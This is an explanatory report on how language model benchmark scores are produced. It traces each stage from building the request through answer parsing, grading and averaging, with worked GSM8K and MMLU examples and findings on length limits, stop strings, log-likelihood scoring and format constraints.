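# How language model benchmarks are scored: request, answer parsing and grading, and the errors each stage adds

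## What are the stages between a benchmark question and its score?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, most with a known correct answer, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Because benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of tasks, a program called a *harness* usually does the scoring. For each task, the harness builds a prompt, sends it to the model, collects the response, looks for an answer in it and checks whether that answer is right. It then averages the results.

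The model performs only one of these steps, and the others can change the score substantially. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B once over 1,319 school mathematics problems, then scored the same output with three different rules for finding the final number. The rules gave accuracies of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%.

Projects use different names for these stages. In this report, the *request* is everything the harness sends for one item: the question, any worked examples, instructions for formatting the answer, a length limit, and the strings at which the model should stop writing. The *reply* is the raw text that comes back or, in some set-ups, a set of probabilities. The *parser* (often called an "extractor" or "filter") extracts an answer from the reply. The *grader* (also called a "scorer", "verifier" or "judge") compares that answer with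 the *reference answer*, which the benchmark's makers take to be correct, and gives a verdict. The score is the average of the verdicts.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, write the process as one nested function. For a benchmark b and a model m, the score is

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

The formula works from the inside out. D is the dataset, P turns its rows into prompts, I runs the model on those prompts under particular settings, E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the item scores into a single number. The model is involved only in I. Whoever built or ran the benchmark decides everything else, and Berriche and colleagues count nine settings that have to be fixed, from the prompt template to which items count in the denominator. Their E covers both the parser and the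 grader, but the two are better kept separate because they fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

### One item from question to score

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The question is how much she makes per day. She sells nine eggs, so the answer is $18.

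In a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, this item is a row with a question column and an answer column. The answer column holds a short worked solution, with the final answer, 18, on its last line after four hash marks. So even the reference answer needs some parsing before a reply can be compared with it.

The harness first builds the request. A simple template puts "Question:" before the text and "Answer:" after it. EvalScope, one of several harnesses that include GSM8K, expects the final answer inside a LaTeX box command. A correct reply can be marked wrong if the request doesn't specify the format the parser accepts. For example, suppose the harness sends the plain template and the model ends with "so Janet makes $18 every day". A parser that accepts only a number after four hash marks would miss this answer, even though the request didn't mention hash marks.

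The model then replies. Suppose it starts with the subtraction to get nine eggs, then multiplies to get 18. If a length limit or a stop string ends the reply after the subtraction, the harness receives text without the 18, and no later step can recover it.

The parser comes next, and it can fail in two ways. In a *parsing failure*, it returns nothing even though the reply contains an answer, as with the missing hash marks. In a *wrong extraction*, it returns something other than the reply's final answer. For example, a rule that takes the last number in the text gets 9 instead of 18 from "Janet makes $18 every day by selling 9 eggs." Wrong extractions are harder to notice because they look just like wrong answers, while a parsing failure leaves an empty field.

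Even if the parser correctly returns "18.00", a grader that compares strings character by character will mark it incorrect when the reference answer is "18". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls the general difficulty the Key Problem: there are many ways to write the same thing, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two texts mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. A few rules about commas, currency signs and decimals resolve most of the difficulty for whole numbers, but not for sentences.

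A correct reply can still score zero at the averaging stage. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, a grader can return its verdict as a word, which a converter then turns into a number. According to Inspect's *Custom Scorers*, the default converter turns any word it has no mapping for into 0.0, and it has no mapping for "pass". A custom grader that returns "pass" for the duck problem would therefore give the model 0.0, unless the grader's author also supplied a converter.

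Each of these can produce a *false negative*, a correct reply that the pipeline marks wrong. The cut-off reply is a borderline case, because the text the harness received doesn't contain the answer. A *false positive* is a wrong reply that the pipeline marks correct. Inspect's built-in "includes" grader can easily produce one on this item, because it only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the reply, and "$180" contains "18". The table applies three rules to six possible endings of a reply. The first two rules compare the extracted number with "18" as a string.

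| End of the reply | Number after four hash marks | Last number in the text | "18" anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hash marks, then 18 | correct | correct | correct |
| Janet makes $18 every day. | false negative | correct | correct |
| Janet makes $18 every day by selling 9 eggs. | false negative | false negative | correct |
| Janet makes $18.00 every day. | false negative | false negative | correct |
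| Janet makes $180 every day. | wrong, as it should be | wrong, as it should be | false positive |
| 9 × 2 = 18, less $4 for muffins, so she makes $14. | wrong, as it should be | wrong, as it should be | false positive |

In this table, the loosest rule produces no false negatives but accounts for both false positives. Numerical tolerance can also cause false positives. A sample grader in the Inspect documentation takes the last number in a reply and accepts it if it is within 1% of the reference. For a reference of 18, the margin is 0.18, so a reply of $18.15 would pass.

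### How lm-evaluation-harness does it

lm-evaluation-harness is an open-source program that Biderman and colleagues maintain, and many published scores come from it. Its design follows the stages closely. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, an evaluation runs like this:

1. The harness loads the dataset. A task file, which is a short text file of settings, contains one template that turns a row into a prompt and another that gives the reference answer.
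2. Each row becomes one or more requests. The task file also fixes their type: the model either generates text until it reaches a stop string, or computes the probability of a text that the harness supplies.
3. The model processes the requests, and the harness attaches each raw reply to the request that produced it.
4. Filters process the stored replies. One filter might search for a pattern such as "The answer is" followed by a number, and the next might keep only the first of several replies.
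5. A scorer compares each filtered reply with the reference answer, merges the results if the model answered the same item several times, and combines the items into one number, usually a mean.
6. The harness prints the results with their standard errors.

The source code reproduced in lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* shows the break between steps 3 and 4. Right after the loop that collects the replies, a programmer has commented that the model can be deleted from this point on. All the code below that comment works on stored replies.

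This is why the harness can run several chains of filters over one set of replies and report a separate row of results for each chain. In the GSM8K example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters*, the model answers every problem 64 times. One chain scores only the first reply. Another extracts a number from each of the 64 replies and takes the most common number, and a third does the same with the first eight. If the first reply to the duck problem ends in 14 but 40 of the 64 end in 18, the first chain marks the item wrong and the second marks it correct. The order of the filters also matters. If the vote came before the extraction, it would compare whole replies, and hardly any two would be identical.

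The harness also reports two scores for ordinary GSM8K runs. The documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, lists them as "strict-match" and "flexible-extract". XTuner, a library for training models, has a GSM8K parser with the same two modes. The strict mode requires the four hash marks, and the flexible mode takes the last number it finds. A reader who sees only that a model scored 85% on GSM8K can't know which of the two scores that is.

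A task file can be valid and still produce a meaningless score. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* contains a sample GSM8K task for beginners. Its reference answer is the dataset's entire answer column, its metric is exact string match, and it has no filter. Run as printed, it would mark a reply of "18" wrong because the reply doesn't match the whole worked solution. The sample is meant to show the syntax, but someone who copied it would get a score near zero from a model that solves almost every problem. The same page describes exact match as the default metric for generated text, whereas lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* gives no default for such tasks and requires the author to name a metric. It is therefore safer to name the metric in the task file.

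The last part of step 5 also involves a choice. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, depends on whether the harness averages over all questions or averages the 57 subject scores. Biderman and colleagues put the difference at several percentage points, and published results often omit the method.

Anyone who wants to grade the replies again later has to save them. In lm-evaluation-harness, the Python interface saves them by default, while the command line requires an option and an output folder. Another option generates and saves the replies without computing any metric. The harness's *CLI Reference* lists commands only for running evaluations, listing tasks and validating task files, so regrading means either writing a script to grade the saved replies or running the harness again with replies from its cache.

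### How Inspect defers scoring

Inspect has such a command. By default, Inspect scores replies as part of the run, but according to its *Scoring Workflow*, a user can turn this off, which leaves a log file with all the replies and no scores. A second command, `inspect score`, then grades the log. It uses the original task's grader unless the user names another one, which can be built in, come from an installed package or be a file on the user's computer.

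For the duck problem, an evaluator could run GSM8K once with scoring off. She then grades the log with a rule that looks for the number at the end of the reply, reads some of the items marked incorrect, and finds replies that end in "by selling 9 eggs". She writes a better rule and grades the same log again. By default, Inspect puts the new scores next to the old ones, so she can list the items on which the two rules differ. It can also overwrite the old scores, which makes the file tidier but removes the comparison. The command writes its results to a new file by default, so the original log is unchanged.

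The documentation shows the same approach with language models as graders, using a short loop that runs four grader models over one log and plots the results. Inspect also lets users correct the scores of single items. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, Inspect records the earlier score in a history, along with the name of the person who changed it and the reason, and then recomputes the averages.

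The two harnesses separate the stages differently. In lm-evaluation-harness, the filter and the metric are separate settings, and the user normally chooses both before the run. In Inspect, the user can add the grader much later, but a single function usually does both the parsing and the comparing. An Inspect log can still show the two steps separately, because the function can store the text it extracted in an optional field called "answer". The documentation strongly recommends filling this field whenever a grader extracts something. Without it, the log contains the reply and the verdict but not the extracted text.

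Deferred scoring works only if the log contains everything the grader needs. A test that has to inspect files an AI agent left in a temporary container, for example, cannot run again after the container is gone. Re-scoring an Inspect log also runs code named in the log, so the documentation advises re-scoring only logs from a trusted source.

### What to save for a later re-score

| What to save | What it is for |
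|---|---|
| The full request, with its settings | Shows which answer format the model had instructions to use |
| The raw reply, before any trimming | The only material a new parser can work on |
| The stopping reason and the length of the reply | Separates finished replies from cut-off ones |
| The reference answer and an identifier for the item | Lets someone correct a faulty reference later |
| The parsed answer | Separates parser errors from grader errors |
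| The verdict, with the grader's explanation | Allows item-by-item comparison with another grader |
| A reason for each failed item | Shows whether the model, the grader or the scoring code failed |
| Versions of model, harness, task, inference software and grader | Makes it possible to repeat the run, or to explain why a repeat differs |

Harnesses save some of this automatically. lm-evaluation-harness records its exact code version, the random seeds, and details of the computer and the tokenizer (which splits text into the word pieces a model works with). Inspect can export a run's complete configuration from its log, in a form that starts the same run again. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* also has a small set of labels for the reasons: a reply in the wrong format, an empty reply, or a grader model that gave no usable verdict. When the model answers an item several times and the labels differ,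 merging the results can discard the labels, so it helps to keep the score of each attempt.

It is easy to forget to record why a reply stopped. Verma recommends that every report of accuracy also give the length limit, the actual lengths of the replies, the share of replies that hit the limit and the stopping conditions. Reports also often omit the inference software, the program that runs the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which Pape and colleagues changed only this program, keeping the weights, prompts, precision and hardware fixed. The GSM8K accuracy of one reasoning model varied by 16.60 percentage points across five such programs.

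Someone has to read the model's raw reply to tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or the parser. For example, one saved record on Hugging Face, from a GSM8K run with a harness called lighteval, covers a problem about a man who types 47 words per minute, then 52, then five more than that. The average of the three speeds is 52. The record gives the question, the stop string, an extracted reference answer of 52, an extracted prediction of 34 and a score of 0. Those fields explain the score, but not whether the model answered 34 or the parser picked up a 34 from somewhere in the working.

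Reasoning models often depart from the answer format they are asked for, which gives researchers who work with them a particular reason to keep the raw text. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) therefore stores all generations before extracting any answers, and uses a language model as the parser instead of each benchmark's own search patterns.

### What separate stages make possible

The most obvious benefit of saving replies is that researchers can fix parsing or grading errors without rerunning the tested model. A laptop can run a search pattern over a thousand saved replies in moments. Generating the replies again requires a graphics processor or a paid service, and can take hours if they contain long chains of reasoning. If the grader is a language model, re-scoring requires one grader call per item.

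Berriche and colleagues distinguish *re-scoring*, which changes a late stage and reuses the stored replies, from *re-generation*, which changes an early stage and so produces new replies. Re-scoring also isolates the effect of the changed stage, whereas re-generated replies may differ by chance. By re-scoring, the researchers found that the choice of parser changed the results of eight of their ten models. The median change was 1.3 percentage points and the largest was 79.7, so testing a parser on a typical model would not have revealed how much it could change another model's result.

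Verma's accuracies of 90.37% and 54.59% on 1,319 problems correspond to 1,192 and 720 correct answers, so 472 more problems counted as solved under the most generous rule than under the harshest one. This difference alone does not show that the generous rule is right, since a rule that takes the last number will sometimes match the reference answer by accident. To check, a person can read a sample of the items on which the rules differ.

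Separate records also make it possible to assign an error to a stage, which final verdicts alone do not. For *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), human reviewers checked the reference answer, raw output, extracted answer and grader's reasoning for each of 200 questions. They judged the extraction correct in 199 cases. The grader was right on 198 of the 199 questions they confirmed to be answerable, and its one real error was a false positive. Neither stage therefore needs urgent repair. If only 170 extractions had been correct, the reviewers could have traced the problem to the parser.

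Re-scoring cannot fix errors from the request stage. If a saved reply addresses the wrong task or was cut off too early, changing the parser or grader will not correct it.

### Where the stages run together

In *log-likelihood scoring*, a common method for multiple-choice questions, there is no parser at all. The model writes nothing. The harness supplies the question and each answer option in turn, and reads off how probable the model finds that option. Biderman and colleagues give the definition. For a question x and an option y that consists of m tokens (words or pieces of words), the log-probability of the option is the sum over its tokens:

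$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. If the duck problem came with the options 14, 18, 26 and 32, the harness would compute a value for each and mark the item correct if 18 had the highest. This method rules out errors in reply format and answer extraction.

Scoring options by log-probability needs no parser, but the result depends on how the log-probabilities are compared. Every extra token adds another negative number to an option's sum, so long options tend to lose. For example, if one option has two tokens and a total of −4, and another has six tokens and a total of −6, the first wins on the plain sum. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2 and −1, so the second wins. lm-evaluation-harness reports one accuracy from the plain sums and another after dividing by length in bytes,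 and it can compute both from the same saved probabilities. A third method subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question. This requires extra requests to the model, so it can't be applied afterwards if the original run left them out.

Scores remain sensitive to format even without a parser. Biderman and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. When the harness scored the text of each answer, the model got 72.4%. When the prompt listed the options with letters and the harness scored the letters, it got 26.5%, which is about what guessing would give. After reading what the model wrote under the second format, they concluded that it was failing to follow the format on questions it could answer in another form. A parser would probably have found some replies unreadable, which would have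 hinted at the problem, whereas log-likelihood scoring shows only a low score.

The method has also become harder to apply, because many commercial services do not give out the probabilities. With those services, evaluators have to let the model write its answer and then parse it. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, switching between the two methods changed the scores of eight out of ten models, by a median of 2.8 percentage points and at most 40.9.

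Parsing and grading also merge when a language model grades the whole reply. Inspect's built-in version fills a template with the question, the complete reply, the reference answer and instructions, and sends it to a grader model. The grader model finds the answer and judges it in one step, so the evaluator doesn't have to write a pattern for every way of stating a result. The grader model's output is also free text, so Inspect still has to parse it to find the verdict. If it finds none, the item has no score.

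Combining extraction and grading leaves a gap in the record. In the simplified code for this grader in Inspect's documentation, the "answer" field holds the part of the grader's text that contains the verdict, not the answer the grader attributed to the tested model. If the grader marks "Janet makes $18 every day by selling 9 eggs" as incorrect, the log doesn't show directly whether it took 9 for the answer or rejected 18. The grader's written explanation may help, if it gave one. Alternatively, a language model can do only the extraction. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, a fixed extractor model reduces every reply to a short answer, which is then passed to the verification step. The extraction can still be wrong, but anyone can find the error by comparing the recorded answer, 9 in this example, with the 18 in the reply.

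## How does the request limit what later stages can recover?

The request largely determines what a saved reply contains, because it sets how long the model may write, where it must stop and what format it should use. A bad setting usually appears in the results as a parsing failure or a wrong answer, so people can easily mistake it for a fault in the parser or the model.

### Length limits

The length limit is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate for one item. Verma varied only this limit across runs of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

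| Length limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Almost all of the increase comes between 128 and 512 tokens, since this model's replies average about 290 tokens when the limit doesn't cut them off. In a second sweep, Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096. Seven final answers changed, none of them from wrong to right, and the average reply grew by only three tokens. A high limit uses few extra tokens on this benchmark because the model stops when it has finished.

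In the 256-token row, 40.8% of the replies finished and 51.55% were correct, so at least 10.75% of all replies were correct despite being *truncated* (cut off at the limit). This can happen when a model states its answer and then keeps writing. A harness that threw out every truncated reply would lose those correct answers.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) has definitions that separate the two groups. If ρ(b) is the share of replies that a limit of b tokens cuts off, α_c is the accuracy of the finished replies and α_t is the accuracy of the truncated ones, then

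$$\text{accuracy}(b) = (1-\rho(b))\,\alpha_c + \rho(b)\,\alpha_t$$

With a limit of 512 tokens, a reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K was 99.0% for responses that finished and 31.8% for those that were cut off. A better parser can raise the accuracy of cut-off responses a little by finding partial answers, but it can't change how many responses are cut off. At 128 tokens, the cut-off responses contained almost no answers to find, and their accuracy was close to zero.

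Many apparent parser errors occur because the token limit cut the reply off. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), answer extraction failed on 9.77% of replies at a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 9.61% of replies were truncated. With the same parser and a limit of 5,120 tokens, the two figures fell to 3.29% and 3.20%.

Reasoning models have a further problem because their reasoning and answer usually share one token limit. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256, the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. Much larger limits can run out too. In six evaluations of Qwen models on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found 17 replies that spent all 32,768 tokens on reasoning and gave no final answer. The study sensibly records these separately from requests that returned nothing, since resending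 a failed request may help, but repeating a run with too small a limit probably won't.

A low score under a tight token limit doesn't show that the problems need long replies. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting a Qwen 4B model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of replies hit the limit. Two versions of the model trained to reason more briefly also averaged about 2,000 tokens but scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

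Since some models write more than others, applying the same output limit to all of them can change their ranking. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) therefore gives three accuracies for each model: on all items, on the items that model finished, and on the items that all four tested models finished. Accuracy on a model's own finished items overstates its performance, because it tends to finish the easier ones. The items that every model finished allow a fairer comparison, but at low limits there may be very few. Anyone who saved the replies and their stopping reasons can compute all three figures.

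### Stop strings

A model trained only to continue text may answer a question and then write another question. Harnesses use stop strings to prevent this, but a correct answer can contain the stop string and be cut off.

This happened in 2023 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The leaderboard had just added DROP, a benchmark whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a paragraph. DROP's grader compares the words in the reply with those in the reference answer and computes an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the reply. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other benchmarks.

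Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* (2023), a post about the investigation, first describes a fault in the grader. One model correctly answered "10", then left a blank line and began an invented passage about a 2011 census. The grader splits text at spaces but not at line breaks, so "10" stayed joined to the next word, "Passage". The grader then converts numbers to a standard form. This changed the reference answer to "10.0" but left the model's answer unchanged, because "10" joined to "Passage" couldn't be parsed as a number. A later step separated the two words, but the grader then compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match.

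That didn't explain everything. The company looked more closely at five models with the team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring evaluation results. None of the five had got any decimal answers right, and good models that wrote long replies had lower scores. Both patterns came from using the full stop as a stop string. A model writing 12.25 was cut off at 12. A model that answered correctly and then started an invented passage continued until the passage's first full stop, and the extra words lowered its score. In the census example, six unwanted words would have reduced F1 to 0.25 even if the 10 had matched.

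Hugging Face tried to repair the scores by cutting each saved reply at the first line break and grading it again. This removed the invented passages and left numbers like the 10 standing alone, where the grader could recognise them. The new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other benchmarks.

The repair could not recover the missing ".25". In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the reply matched it up to the decimal point. Of the remaining replies, 40% ended in a number that the stop string might have cut off. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, and the full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. The harness also followed DROP's official code closely, so a proper fix required a new version of the benchmark's scoring. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

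GSM8K had a similar fault on the same leaderboard because one of its stop strings was a colon. A user in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* gave the typing-speed problem from the previous section as an example. The reply ended at "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:", just before the calculation that gives 52. A parser that takes the last number would return 3, which looks like an arithmetic error. The harness's developers had already changed the stop strings, but the leaderboard team lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models. For the time being, models that tended to put a colon before a calculation kept their lower scores.

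### Scoring paths for multiple-choice questions

In multiple-choice benchmarks, the request also determines whether the harness gets a written answer, the probabilities of the answer letters, or the probabilities of the full answer texts. In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA-65B's MMLU score was about 0.49 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while the model's developers had reported about 0.64. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) compares three programs that run MMLU.

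| Implementation | What it uses as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The most probable of the letters A to D | 0.636 | 0.558 | 0.262 |
| HELM, Stanford's harness | The letter the model writes | 0.637 | 0.571 | 0.256 |
| lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 version | The most probable full option, letter and text together | 0.488 | 0.527 | 0.333 |

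The original code considers only the four letters, so if the model's most probable next word is "Zygote", it still picks the most probable letter, whereas HELM marks the item wrong. The two methods gave nearly the same scores here, probably because both put five solved examples in the prompt, which encourages models to answer with a letter. Scoring the full options lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 percentage points, putting it behind Falcon-40B. But it raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score from near the 25% expected from guessing to 33%, so it didn't lower every model's score. The prompts also differed in small ways, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

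A log of these runs may not be enough to convert one score into another. If it holds only the total log-probability of "A. It damaged support for the US model...", nobody can calculate the probability of the letter A alone from it. After the harness's developers changed their method to match the original, Hugging Face had to rerun all the models.

Chat models are meant to be prompted with a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. When the model wrote its answer under the chat template, it scored 77.2% without examples and 75.2% with five. Comparing answer probabilities after a plain prompt with five examples gave 75.8%. But when Verma used the chat template and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, the score was 21.1%, worse than guessing. This method relies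 on the model starting its reply with a letter, and under this template it often didn't.

The gap between scores from written answers and scores from probabilities behind a chat template depends on the model. It was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction. Even with a compatible method, other choices can change the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

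### When the first token and the written answer disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answer letter that was most probable at the start of a model's reply with the answer the model went on to write. They used a trained classifier to read the written replies. On MMLU, the two disagreed for 51.4% of questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 13.2% with the 70-billion-parameter version and 9.0% with Mixtral 8x7B.

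Accuracy shows much less of this disagreement. The small Llama 2 model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first letters, a difference of 6.1 points, although the two methods gave different answers on half the questions. On many of those questions, both answers were wrong.

Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure". Others were refusals, and the small Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. The first-letter method still assigned it an answer to each one, so it received some marks for replies that no user would have counted as correct. The prompt could also distort the probabilities. On a set of opinion questions, Wang and colleagues showed the models a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". C was then the most probable letter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt just told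 it to start with a letter.

Even when the first token is a valid option letter, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which first-token scoring counts as A. It proposes having the harness write the opening words of the reply, so that the natural next token is the option's letter. Alternatively, the harness can take the answer from the model's written reply. On MMLU, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored higher than first-token probabilities.

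Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* describes HELM's 2024 MMLU leaderboard, which scored the letter each model wrote because many services don't return probabilities. Claude 3 models replied in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Across all the models, their scores differed from the developers' own by up to 5.0 percentage points.

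### Does a required format lower accuracy?

Evaluators usually make replies easy to parse by asking for a fixed format, often JSON, a text format with named fields such as "reasoning" and "answer". The harness can also enforce the format through *constrained decoding*. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest. If the required format makes the model reason worse, it will give more wrong answers, and even a perfect parser can't correct them.

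*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with requested JSON, with the "JSON mode" that several services offer, and with a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. Stricter formats generally gave lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, but JSON mode often matched or beat free text on classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

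One cause was the order of the fields. In a task that asks for the last letters of four names, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) describes a more extreme case. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 10% when the request required a function call, because the model filled in the call without writing out any reasoning. JSON mode alone lowered its accuracy by nine points, which was not statistically significant.

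Tam and colleagues used a language model to extract the answers and concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. For Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, only about 0.15% of the JSON replies failed to parse, while the gap in accuracy was 38 points. But parsing errors probably caused much of one of their largest losses. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.99% when the prompt just asked for JSON and 23.44% when it also specified the fields. According to their error table, 60.07% of this model's JSON replies to GSM8K failed to parse. Asking a model to repair the broken replies raised the scores, which would not have worked if the answers had been missing.

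Later that year came a sharp reply from a company that sells software for constrained decoding. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, pointed out that the free-text and JSON prompts had not been equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told the model that it "must use the tool", without mentioning JSON or describing a tool. With matching prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better under constrained decoding:

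| Task | Free generation | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last letters | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled objects | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Kurt also parsed some of the original study's saved free-text replies again. A strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 0.35, the study's own extractor model 0.57, and a looser set of patterns 0.61. He wrote the looser patterns after seeing what the strict one had missed in the same data, so 0.61 is a favourable figure. The answers were in the saved text, so better patterns could find them without running the model again. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, agreed that the original study had major flaws but didn't accept that formats are harmless.

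Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that constraints on the answer can't hurt under certain conditions. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning the model has already written, and Y* the correct answer. At step t, let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the format allows. Constrained decoding removes the other tokens and scales up the rest, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

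$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_{t} Z_t} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

Each Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers the probability. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to the correct letter, 0.2 to a wrong letter and 0.2 to a stray quotation mark. Blocking the quotation mark raises the correct letter's probability to 0.75.

The proof assumes that R stays the same and that the format allows the correct answer. When the model writes its reasoning inside a JSON field, the constraint applies to the reasoning as well, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it can then raise or lower accuracy. They also define accuracy so that only one exact string is correct. A free-text reply that words the right answer differently therefore counts as a failure, which favours constrained decoding in the comparison.

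In their experiments, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when the prompt and expected format were the same. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from restricting the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters. Such a rule gives the decoder information about the answer, so the score isn't quite comparable with one from free text. Forcing the models to begin with a fixed phrase, "Let's think step by step", generally helped on GSM8K and on the 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, but it lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 6.6% on AIME.

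Two other 2026 studies separate the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it, and they disagree about which matters more. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Verma measured the two effects on 200 GSM8K problems with thinking mode off:

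| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

In Verma's tests, the request helped two of the models, while enforcement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points. Verma titled the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", but that conclusion rests heavily on one model. The studies are closer than they seem on Qwen3-8B, which both tested. Enforcement lowered its score by 1.2 points in Verma's runs and by about two points on average in those of Lee and colleagues. The studies differ on the effect of the request, perhaps because Verma's task, GSM8K, is easier than the tasks Lee and colleagues used. Unequal prompts don't easily explain the Llama result, since Verma kept the task and the JSON fields the same.

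The problem may be much smaller in newer commercial models. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss from format requests in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Enforcing less common formats could still cause large losses. With XML enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points, and it sometimes wrote a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

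Errors elsewhere in the pipeline can also distort these comparisons. Lee and colleagues first graded their mathematics problems with fixed rules, which missed correct answers inside XML or LaTeX markup and made the loss look larger than it was, so they switched to a language model as grader. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, although it normally gets about 92% on GSM8K, because thinking mode was still on and the length limit cut off the replies before the answer. A different grader could correct Lee and colleagues' scores, but Verma had to run the model again.

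The safest approach in these studies is to let the model answer freely and convert the answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with one-step formatting and worsened it in two. The conversion requires a second model call and can introduce errors, but the free-text reply remains available for checking.

### Faults at the model provider

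Even a well-designed request can get a damaged reply. Evaluators often use models through commercial providers, several of which may offer the same open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested open models from different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies well below the length limit. Others applied a lower limit than they advertised. In one case, a setting for how much the model should reason was lost between an intermediary service and the provider, so the low, medium and high settings all gave the same performance.

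Some providers also rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. For this comparison, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, which lowered some providers' scores considerably. It normally resolves such errors before publishing model scores.

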